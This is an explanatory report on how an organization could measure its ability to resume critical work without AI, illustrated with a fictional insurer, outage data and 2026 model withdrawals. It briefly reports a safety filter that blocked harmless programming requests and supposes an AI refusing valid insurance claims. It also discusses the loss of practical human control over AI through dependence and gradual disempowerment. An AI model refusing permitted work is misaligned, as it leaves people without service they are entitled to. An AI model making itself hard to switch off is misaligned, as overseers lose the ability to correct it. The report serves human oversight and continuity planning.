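# Measuring how quickly an organization could resume operations without AI

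## What resuming work without AI means and why it is measured

Reversibility is an organization's practical ability to return its work from AI to people. AI here means systems based on machine learning, including language models, which produce text, and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks in several steps. It does not include ordinary software that follows fixed rules. Suppose the claims team at a fictional insurer uses AI to read each claim, compare it with the customer's policy and propose a payment, which a member of staff approves. One morning the AI stops responding. Claims keep arriving, the policies are still on file and the payment system works, but staff now have to read each claim, find the clause that applies and decide how much to pay. A few people on the team did this for years, but others joined after the AI came in and have only ever approved its proposals. Nobody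 knows how many claims the team can settle by evening, or how many of those decisions will be right.

The team is now attempting manual operation, in which people do the work with ordinary software and records but without AI. When an insurer's computers fail, it loses access to its records, and its staff mostly wait for engineers to restore it. If the insurer loses only its AI, it still has its records, search function and spreadsheets, but no longer has the AI to read and judge the material. A plan for a computer failure therefore does little to prepare an insurer for losing its AI. A second data centre does not help if the provider has withdrawn the model, and paper forms are no use to someone who has the claim on the screen but does not know how to assess it.

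A critical function is work whose interruption would cause serious harm to customers, the public or the organization within a stated time. The stated time matters because an insurer can put off its yearly price review for a week, but perhaps not for a year. Each critical function has a critical path, the chain of steps that must all work for the function to deliver its result. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers in the United Kingdom, gives an example from share dealing in its supervisory statement on operational resilience. If a firm's risk managers must clear a trade before it goes through, that clearance is part of the critical path, and a failure there stops the trade even though customers never see the step. Similarly, at the fictional insurer, a failure in the AI that only checks whether a policy covers the claim can hold up every payment.

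### Planned recovery and acceptable disruption

Business continuity planning, which means preparing to keep working through a disruption, already has two terms for how long an interruption may last. A recovery time objective is the planned time to restore a service, or something the service needs, after a failure. An impact tolerance is the greatest acceptable disruption. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires firms to express it as a length of time, adding other measures where they help, and to set it at the point where any further disruption would put the firm's safety and soundness at risk. Insurers must also consider the protection of policyholders, and some firms must also consider the stability of the financial system.

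The rules for impact tolerances apply well to AI. Firms must assume that a disruption will happen, regardless of its cause or probability, so it doesn't matter that an AI provider rarely fails. A tolerance must also hold at peak times. It can combine time with volume. For example, a firm might decide not to deliver less than a certain percentage of its normal capacity for longer than a specified period. This is close to what this report calls the service floor, the lowest volume and quality of output that is acceptable during an interruption.

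A recovery time objective has to fit within the impact tolerance. If a firm can tolerate 24 hours without a service, it might plan to have the AI behind it running again in eight. The firm chooses both figures rather than measuring them by watching people do the work. The eight-hour target is also relevant only if the AI will be restored. If the provider has withdrawn the model, or managers have switched it off because they no longer trust it, staff must reach the service floor by hand within the 24 hours.

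Resuming quickly is not always the right aim. The Prudential Regulation Authority points out that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot confirm that its underlying data is accurate. An insurer could face this problem if its AI system had been making unnoticed mistakes for weeks. Staff would have to find out which records were reliable before resuming work.

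Four measures are candidates for describing how well an organization could cope:

- Time to manual operation runs from the loss of AI until people hold the function at or above its service floor.
- The share of functions with a tested manual procedure counts those for which staff have a written way of working without AI that they have used successfully, under stated conditions, within a stated period.
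- The number of people qualified for each function shows how many could do the work without AI, as against how many hold the job title.
- The number of AI dependencies on critical paths counts the steps that stop, or fall below their required quality, when an AI system goes away.

An organization can score well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a team may have an excellent written procedure but only two people who can follow it.

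### Keeping the service running and keeping control of the AI

The plainer reason for measuring is continuity of service, which matters whatever one thinks about the long-term future of AI. Customers need their claims paid whatever has gone wrong at the insurer. The Prudential Regulation Authority assumes in its policy that disruptions will occur from time to time, and it expects firms to stay within their impact tolerances whether or not they rely on outside suppliers. An insurer that rents its AI from another company cannot repair it, so its own staff may be the only part of the recovery it controls. The board can use the results to decide where spending would help most.

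The other reason concerns control. Suppose the board of the fictional insurer learns that its AI may be refusing valid claims. The board has the right to switch the system off whether or not the claims team can hold the service floor by hand. If the team can, switching off means some overtime and slower replies. If it cannot, customers with burst pipes and wrecked cars get nothing, and the board may well leave a suspect system running while somebody investigates.

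Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat dependence on AI as one reason an off switch may not be enough. The paper examines how a failure could start, spread and get past each safeguard, but despite its title it makes no forecast. The usual case for the off switch assumes that people can spot the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and stop those parts without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last assumption. An organization can keep its legal authority and its physical access to the machines and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned with whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", not whether people hold a nominal right to withdraw it. They suggest independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for the transition.

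Sienicki and Sienicki also break the capacity to intervene into six factors: whether people can locate the process, observe it, isolate it and act with real authority, how far important functions depend on it, and how much independent fallback exists. They write this capacity as a mathematical function but don't specify its form or give it values. The four measures would quantify dependence and fallback but not the other four factors, so a team with excellent manual skills could still fail to stop an AI system whose faults it never detects.

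An organization could get into this position without anyone wanting it to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation on the scale of whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people reasonably well off and cooperative. As AI replaces that labour and thought, they have less need to do so. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, where a government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

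Firms that give AI more authority decide faster and spend less, so competitors that insist on strict human oversight fall behind. Firms and workers also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, possibly well before AI can do the whole job. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. As fewer skilled people remain, the case for automating the rest of the work grows stronger, which further discourages investment in the skill. The feared result is an irreversible loss of human influence, which could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each manager makes sensible decisions.

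This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, not on a record of organizations that tried to switch off their AI and found they could not do without it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, among others, and argues that such accounts all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, much of the pressure on firms would presumably ease. But the argument about control in a single organization requires far weaker assumptions than the argument about civilization. An insurer that cannot pay claims without its current AI already has the problem, even if AI does not improve further.

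### How AI differs from electricity

A sensible objection is that organizations already depend on many technologies they could not give up. A hospital cannot run for long without electricity, and few insurers could go back to card indexes, but nobody concludes that the power grid governs the hospital or that the database governs the insurer. Requiring every function to survive the loss of every tool would also be ruinously expensive. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the main point of this objection. Dependence and temporary delegation are not disempowerment in their sense, which requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. They also doubt that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, since automated planning, learning from feedback and the copying of software all have long histories.

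Any difference between relying on AI and relying on electricity has to come from the job the AI does. Electricity powers the office where people decide claims, whereas AI can decide the claims itself. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to understand when and how to apply it. AI can increasingly do both the calculation and the reasoning about when to use it. When an organization hands over that kind of judgement, its staff lose practice at the skill they would need to tell whether the AI was doing well. Unlike a power cut, which everyone notices, a slow drift in claims decisions is visible only to someone who can still assess a claim unaided.

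An organization may also want to stop an AI system because its decisions look wrong, even if it is running normally, whereas hospitals don't turn off mains power because they doubt the electricity. Being able to stop the AI system in this situation is part of supervising it.

A backup generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, but the substitute for an AI system's judgement is a practised person or another AI system. The second system may share the first one's fault, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, deployments built on the same models, data or infrastructure may have the same weaknesses. A general-purpose model can also serve many functions, so withdrawing it may disrupt several at once.

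By these tests, much AI use is ordinary dependence. A tool that transcribes telephone calls is more like the office computers than a claims assessor, because anyone can replay the recordings and other suppliers could replace the tool. The control argument applies where AI makes judgements in a critical function and the people around it can no longer make them.

### Why a staff list is poor evidence

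An organization that still employs the people who used to do the work may struggle to resume it without AI, because those people may be out of practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which often includes taking over when the automatic control fails. Yet automation removes the practice that operators need for taking over. An experienced operator can change the state of a plant with a few well-judged actions, but after a long spell of only watching may perform like a beginner, who overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because something is usually wrong when it happens.

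Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply to claims work better than her point about the fine timing of a plant operator, which claims work does not demand. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build up this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. They also need to know the current state of the work. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning does not have that time. At the fictional insurer, staff would have to work out which claims the AI had finished, half finished or not started, and the time this takes counts towards the time to manual operation.

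Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to people who oversee AI agents and cites early evidence that such skills fade. Bainbridge proposed letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if managers would not take that idea seriously. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training because its operators so rarely have to step in.

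## Choosing the interruption and the service level to measure against

An organization can't test a claim that it would "resume within a day" until it specifies what it loses, for how long, what service must continue, and what tools remain. At the fictional insurer, the claims team might cope easily if one model fails and the supplier's older model still works, but struggle if it loses both. Two experienced assessors might handle the work for a morning but be exhausted by the end of a month. "Resuming" could mean settling a handful of urgent claims or most of the day's intake. Staff would also lose the tool that searches the policies if it turns out to contain AI.

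A drill can easily leave unclear which tools remain available. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* mentions three possible fallbacks: another AI model, a reduced service, or a temporary return to manual work. Switching to another model is often sensible when one fails, but a drill that allows it tests the second model, not the staff. To measure reversibility, the organization has to assume that all the AI in the function is unavailable, then list the ordinary software and records that people may still use.

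### Outages, withdrawals and deliberate shutdowns

In an outage, the AI stops working and its supplier tries to restore it. Everyone notices, and staff can usually expect the same system back within hours, so they may reasonably put off some of the work.

In a withdrawal, a provider or a government ends access to AI that still works. The organization may get months of notice or none. Waiting is a poor plan because the system may never return and no one is working on a repair.

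The organization may also choose to switch the AI off because it no longer trusts the results, perhaps after what PwC's *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* (2026) calls "silent drift". The insurer's staff would immediately have to recheck old claims as well as settle new ones, and they could not rely on the AI's summaries of those files. The AI could return to use only when somebody had shown that it was fit. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told ITPro that after someone has tampered with an AI system's data, restoring the latest backup may bring the fault back.

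### What outages in 2025 and 2026 suggest about length

Ookla counted six days of major disruption at four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, using problem reports that people submitted to its website Downdetector. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the analysis drew on 3.72 million reports from US users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026, including reports about two cloud computing services. A day counted as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. These figures add up to 51, so a date on which two services failed presumably counts twice.

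Some of the increase may reflect Claude's growing popularity rather than more faults, because complaints also rise with the number of users. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, according to nocode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year*, so Claude's quiet months would have lowered the threshold for its busy ones. The other three services had only 12 major disruption days between them in early 2026.

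User reports also don't show how long a disruption lasted, which is what an organization planning manual work most needs to know. ITPro reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of around two to three hours in early September 2026, which is a better clue to duration.

The reports also don't show what else has stopped working. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, that drew more than 315,000 US reports on 20 October 2025. Such faults can spread to AI services. An insurer whose claims records and AI both depended on the same cloud company could lose access to both at once, and would then need its plan for an ordinary computer failure.

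Average availability is no better a guide to how long an interruption will last. Anthropic reported that software connecting to Claude could reach it about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) converts to roughly 20 hours of disruption. Over a full year, the same percentage would allow about 83 hours. If those hours were spread over 28 interruptions of about three hours each, the insurer's staff might leave most claims until later in the day. If they came as one interruption of nearly three and a half days, staff would have to assess claims themselves.

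### The withdrawals of 2026

Anthropic released a language model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the suspension the same day and gave no end date. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days.

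The case is better evidence of how suddenly a model can disappear than of how much harm follows, because few organizations could have come to depend on Fable 5 for critical work in three days and Anthropic's other models remained available. Those models were not always adequate substitutes, however. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how one writer's software development process, built around Fable 5, stopped because two older models were much less accurate.

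Fable 5 was also slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming and passed them to an older model. An organization in this position would need to test the restored system before sending its manual workers back to their other duties.

OpenAI gave customers of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, much more warning. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to the tool on 12 November, 76 days later. This was the longest notice the contract allowed. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service.

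The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement covering the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. Even under the original plan, developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own access keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). But customers who depended on the models had to prepare for 12 November without knowing that access would be extended. Eleven weeks may be long enough to retrain people and rehearse, whereas users of Fable 5 had no time to do either.

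Governments can also order an organization to stop using a provider. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, the defense secretary formally found that Claude presented a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, although a California court had set aside a parallel designation in August. The department has since told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk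 Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by 13 November.

For the department, this was a deliberate shutdown. The court's majority held that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department distrusted the supplier's intentions; it had not found errors in the AI's work. For contractors, the same order was a withdrawal with no known end, whatever they thought of Claude. Contractors could not be sure whether the ban covered other companies' software that contained Claude, so some might remove Anthropic's products entirely, according to the National Law Review.

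### Setting a service floor

The UK's rules on impact tolerances offer a method for deciding what service must continue. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2021), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, sets an impact tolerance at the point where further disruption could cause "intolerable harm" to any one or more of a firm's clients, or threaten the financial system. An insurance customer with a flooded kitchen may suffer intolerable harm long before the disruption endangers the insurer's own soundness, which also concerns the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

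To find the limit, a firm can follow the PRA's *Impact tolerances* and assume that a service is unavailable for a certain period, then judge the effect. If the effect is tolerable, the firm considers a longer period. It can find a service floor the same way, by assuming that output falls to 90% of normal, then 80%, and asking at each step who would be harmed and how soon.

Choosing a service level requires a way to tell harm from inconvenience. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), written for the insurance market, describes an inconvenience as a short-term effect without adverse financial impact. Harm begins when customers are at a disadvantage, even if the firm can put their finances right afterwards. More serious effects include damage to the firm's safety and soundness. A late acknowledgement letter is therefore an inconvenience, but a family is harmed if it cannot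 move back into its house until someone approves the repairs. Firms can combine this scale with the percentage of customers or transactions affected.

The PRA applies a tolerance to a single disruption, so Ookla's count does not affect where the floor should be. That approach is reasonable for a limit on harm, but an insurer could stay within its tolerance during each of 28 short interruptions in a year and never add up their combined effect. The insurer should therefore keep a separate record of short interruptions.

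Staff could also meet a floor based only on volume by settling the simplest claims and leaving the difficult ones, or by approving everything. The floor therefore needs a limit on wrong decisions, both valid claims refused and invalid claims paid, and a rule about the mix of claims and how long urgent ones may wait. Under the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the harm of keeping it closed until the firm can restore it fully. A claims team that works fast but gets many decisions wrong might fail that test.

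### The fictional insurer's four losses

The fictional insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. Its service floor is 600 claims a day, and its backlog limit is 4,000 claims. It plans for AI outages of 3 hours, 3 days and 30 days, and for one with no known end. In each case, it assumes that all the AI it uses for claims is unavailable, but that its records, ordinary search, spreadsheets and payment system still work.

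The three-hour loss matches the longer of the September 2026 disruptions. The thirty-day loss is somewhat longer than the suspension of Fable 5, and the loss with no known end covers both a government ban and a shutdown caused by distrust. The three-day loss is based on judgement rather than a particular AI outage. The FCA requires firms to test circumstances of varying severity and duration, and a plan that went straight from three hours to a month would miss the point at which postponing work is no longer enough.

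The following figures assume that the insurer starts with no backlog and that claims arrive at the same rate every day.

| Length of loss | Backlog if staff settle 600 a day | Backlog if staff settle none | Average daily output needed to stay within 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Under 1,000 | Under 1,000 | None |
| 3 days | 1,200 | 3,000 | None |
| 30 days | 12,000 | 30,000 | About 867 |
| No known end | Reaches the limit after 10 days | Reaches the limit after 4 days | 1,000 in the long run |

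If the team only meets the service floor, the backlog grows by 400 claims a day and reaches the limit after ten days. That is enough for a three-day loss, but to stay within the limit during a 30-day loss, the team would have to settle an average of about 867 claims a day. If the loss has no known end, people must eventually settle claims as fast as they arrive, because even a small daily shortfall would push the backlog over the limit.

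The insurer needs the floor as well as the backlog limit. With the limit alone, staff could settle nothing for three days and still have only 3,000 claims waiting, while customers with urgent claims received no help.

Errors and busy periods shorten the time before the backlog reaches its limit. Suppose 60 of each day's 600 decisions are wrong and must be redone. The backlog then grows by 460 a day and reaches the limit in under nine days. If a storm doubled the number of claims to 2,000 a day, a team meeting the floor of 600 decisions a day would fall behind by 1,400 a day and pass the limit before the end of the third day.

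## Finding where critical functions depend on AI and on the same providers

The fictional insurer's plan assumes that all the AI it uses for claims becomes unavailable at once. The insurer can't rehearse that without knowing where it uses AI. Some may be built into software it bought for another purpose, and some may be a chatbot that one assessor opens in a browser. A dependency map records each critical function, the steps on its critical path, the AI used in each step and the companies that AI relies on.

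### Tracing each function back to its providers

The insurer should start from its critical functions rather than its AI contracts. A contract shows what the insurer has bought, but not whether losing it would delay a payment. For each function, the mapping team takes a few recent cases, including an awkward one, and follows them from the customer's first call to the final result. The team works with the people who handled the cases, because a process chart may leave out the shortcuts staff use. At each step, the team records who or what did the work, what information the step needed and where the result went.

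The team then looks for AI at every step. The claims assistant is easy to find because the insurer chose it, but AI features inside bought software are harder to find. A telephone system may use a language model to sort calls by urgency, and a document system may have added AI search in a routine update. The insurer must ask each software supplier which features use AI, whose models they run on and what would happen if those models became unavailable. When several AI services failed on 3 September 2026, the programming tool Cursor also had problems, which it attributed to those at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A company that had bought only Cursor might not have listed either model among those it depended on.

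Informal use leaves even less of a trace. An assessor who uses a public chatbot to summarize long medical reports may be settling more claims than she could without it. The team can find some of this use in the office network's web traffic records, but not what people do on their own phones. It will learn more by asking staff, provided they don't expect to be reprimanded for their answers.

For every component it finds, the team records the model and its version, the provider that sells access to it, and the company whose computers run it. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026) recommends also recording the data the AI draws on, its standing instructions and the other systems it can reach. (A BIA, or business impact analysis, is a review of what an interruption would do to an organization.) A change in any of these can alter the AI's behaviour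 without producing an error message. The article also recommends naming, for each AI-dependent process, one person with the authority to suspend the AI. This is a practitioner's advice rather than a study's finding, but following it takes little extra work while the team is already asking questions.

An AI provider may run its models on another company's infrastructure, so the provider's name alone doesn't show where a model runs. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July 2026 to an infrastructure supplier. The supplier's maintenance system extended routine work to additional network devices and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. As service recovered, the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, began dropping traffic and caused a second round of errors. The disruption lasted from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m.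 Pacific time. OpenAI did not name the supplier, so customers cannot tell from its account whether they store their own records with the same company.

Whether an outage affects staff also depends on how they reach the model. Two days earlier, maintenance by an infrastructure provider had disrupted a database that OpenAI uses to sign people in. Some users could not log in to ChatGPT, but those already signed in could keep using it, and OpenAI reported no direct effect on the models or on responses to other companies' software. An insurer whose staff used the website could have lost access that morning, while one whose software connected directly to the model kept working.

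Hosting can also affect the quality of answers. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reported that the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to the Claude model Sonnet 4. Two insurers using a model with the same name could therefore have had different problems, or only one of them could have had any.

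Engineers can test whether the map is accurate by loading a copy of the claims system with old claims, blocking one AI component at a time and watching every later step. They should block the connection themselves and check the network traffic, because some software switches to another model without telling the user. An experienced assessor should also examine the results, since a step may keep running but produce worse work. After testing single components, the engineers block everything from one provider, then everything on one host, and finally all the AI.

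Risk and Resilience Hub also recommends a test in which the AI keeps running but produces wrong results. The engineers could replace some of the cover checks with plausible errors and see how long it takes anyone to notice. Tests on a copy won't find the chatbot on an assessor's phone, so the team still needs its interviews. It also needs to repeat the work when a supplier changes a model or adds an AI feature, because either change makes the old map wrong.

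### Supplier registers and AI bills of materials

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep part of this record in a register of their technology service contracts. A firm must mark the contracts that support critical or important functions. For those contracts, it must also name the important subcontractors and judge how easily it could replace the supplier.

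EU supervisors collect the registers to find companies that many financial firms rely on. In November 2025 they designated 19 of these companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 was mainly a developer of AI models, but a financial firm can depend on a developer without having a contract with it. For example, a bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud has its contract with Microsoft.

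The register is a useful first source of provider names for the insurer's mapping team, but it is organized by contract rather than by step in the work. The standard forms adopted in 2024 have no separate service type for AI, so an AI search feature may appear only as part of a software licence. A free chatbot account that an employee opened does not appear at all.

An AI bill of materials lists the AI components in a product. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components in a file that other software can read. Two widely used formats now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine learning models in 2023, and SPDX 3.0, published in 2024, added profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for how developers trained a model and its known limitations. If the supplier of the telephone system sent such a file with every release, the insurer could see when an update added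 or replaced a language model.

These files are less helpful for tracking where a model is hosted. The bill describes a product as the supplier released it, but a provider can move a rented model to other computers at any time without releasing a new version. The insurer would need a contract clause requiring the provider to report such moves.

### Three ways to count dependencies

The broadest figure is the total number of AI dependencies on critical paths. It includes steps that a standby model could take over, because the insurer's plan assumes that all the AI is unavailable.

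A narrower figure counts only dependencies whose loss alone stops the function, meaning that people can no longer maintain its service floor even though everything else still works. A step is excluded if it has a working standby model or a tested manual procedure, but not if it has only a written plan that nobody has tried.

The insurer can also count, for each provider, the functions that would stop if everything that provider supplies, directly or through other companies' software, were unavailable. The figure to report is the highest count.

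Suppose the fictional insurer examines three functions: settling claims, arranging emergency repairs, and telling customers what their policies cover. AI from provider A performs two steps in claims and one in each of the others, and no function can continue without its AI. The insurer then adds AI that drafts letters and AI that looks for duplicate payments. Losing either would lower the quality of claims work but not stop it. The insurer also arranges for provider B's model to take over both original claims steps and the repairs step if provider A fails.

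| What the insurer counts | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| All AI dependencies | 4 | 6 |
| Dependencies whose loss alone stops a function | 4 | 1 |
| Functions stopped by the loss of the worst provider | 3 | 1 |
| Functions stopped by the loss of all AI | 3 | 3 |

The total has risen by half, yet losing provider A now stops one function instead of three. If managers had a target to reduce the total, these changes would have counted against them. The total also rises when the mapping team searches more carefully. Discovering an assessor's chatbot adds a dependency to the map, although the insurer's reliance on it has not changed. The board may therefore learn more from early totals about how thorough the search was than about risk.

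The bottom row of the table did not change, because a standby model does not prepare staff to work without AI. If the insurer switched off all its AI, the same three functions would still stop. The board should see that figure beside the others, along with a separate count of any functions that people cannot do without AI.

The insurer should repeat the provider count for hosting companies. If providers A and B both rent computers from the same host, losing that host would still stop all three functions.

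### Measuring concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, and an organization can apply it to its own AI. The index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one provider's share, written as a fraction, and n is the number of providers. The index is 1 if a single provider does everything and 1/n if all n providers have equal shares. Squaring makes large shares count for more.

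Suppose four providers handle 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent of the AI work in the fictional insurer's critical functions. The index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36. If the two larger providers run their models with one hosting company and the two smaller ones with another, the hosts have shares of 80 and 20 percent, and the hosts' index is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would have the same index, which is about 2.8 for the providers and 1.5 for the hosts.

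The answer depends on what the shares measure. If the insurer counts requests, a tool that sorts thousands of routine emails could outweigh the one that decides claims. Counting steps on critical paths would suit the purpose better. The insurer has to use the same measure each time, or a change of method will look like a change in risk.

A function can also be fragile when its index is low. Suppose four providers each supply a different essential step in settling claims. If their shares are equal, the index is 0.25, but claims stop whenever any one of them fails. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, at least one is down about 3.9% of the time. With a single provider for all four steps and the same downtime, the index would be 1, but claims would stop 1% of the time. The insurer should therefore read the index together with the count of functions that each provider can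 stop.

Surveys of the financial sector also suggest that hosting is more concentrated than the supply of models. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England and FCA, 2024) found that the three suppliers firms named most often in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. Outside suppliers had implemented a third of all the AI uses in the survey, up from 17% in 2022. The shares of mentions don't measure how much work depended on a supplier, so they cannot show how many functions would stop if it failed.

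The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, listed reliance on a small number of AI suppliers among its main concerns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), its follow-up, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring this reliance and lacked comparable data, so an insurer cannot yet look up how much the whole sector depends on the insurer's AI provider.

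### Why a second provider may not help

A second provider protects the insurer only if it keeps working when the first is down. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, that cause alone takes both down 0.5% of the time, or nearly 44 hours a year, and their separate faults will sometimes coincide as well.

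If two services are each down a fraction p of the time, and a fraction b of that downtime has a shared cause, both are down at once about bp + ((1 − b)p)² of the time. The table applies this formula to two services that are each down 1% of the time.

| Share of each service's downtime with a common cause | Time both are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
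| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

When only a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, the two services fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their outages were independent. An insurer that multiplies two availability figures from its suppliers' websites assumes that none of the downtime has a common cause, usually without having checked.

Two providers can fail together because they share a host, or because of a fault in the insurer's own systems. If a single program sends each claim to one provider or the other, a fault in that program cuts off both. An outage at one provider can also overload another, because people who lose one service may switch to the next. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were down at overlapping times. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributes Perplexity's capacity problems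 to a surge in requests. The surge may have come from users of the other two services, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Some failures come from a provider's own mistakes and would leave a second provider unaffected. On 25 July 2026, two days after the network failure, OpenAI had another disruption because one of its configuration updates was incompatible with an internal service. A standby from another company would have helped that morning. To estimate the fraction of outages that providers share, the insurer would need to sort a long record of its providers' outages by cause, and providers do not always publish causes in enough detail.

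### The outages of 3 September 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (the maker of the chatbot Grok, called SpaceXAI in some reports) all had disruptions on the morning of 3 September 2026. The table gives each company's account, in US Pacific time.

| Company | Period of disruption | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue", with no details |
| xAI | 6:30 to 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
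| OpenAI | From 7:43 a.m., with a fix at about 8:17 | A routing error |

Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status updates. Fifteen minutes after the first update in that record, Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause, but it did not publish the cause. It later listed seven affected models, from the new Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.6. Customers who had planned to fall back on an older Claude model would have found several of them failing too. By 8:25 a.m. only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still had errors. Sonnet 5, which was not on the list, seemed to have brief problems shortly after 9 a.m., according to WIRED.

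xAI's outage affected Grok on the web, in its mobile apps and through its software connections. The company apologized to "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that use its computers. It did not name them or disclose what had gone wrong in Memphis, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported.

OpenAI told WIRED that its routing error made ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex unavailable for some users. The company's status page later recorded another period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Accounts differ on when the trouble ended. Engadget gives 9:55 a.m., which matches the times in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), whereas ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15.

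By the companies' own accounts, some users of all three services had trouble at the same time for at least 34 minutes, from 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Claims about a link between the failures are less certain.

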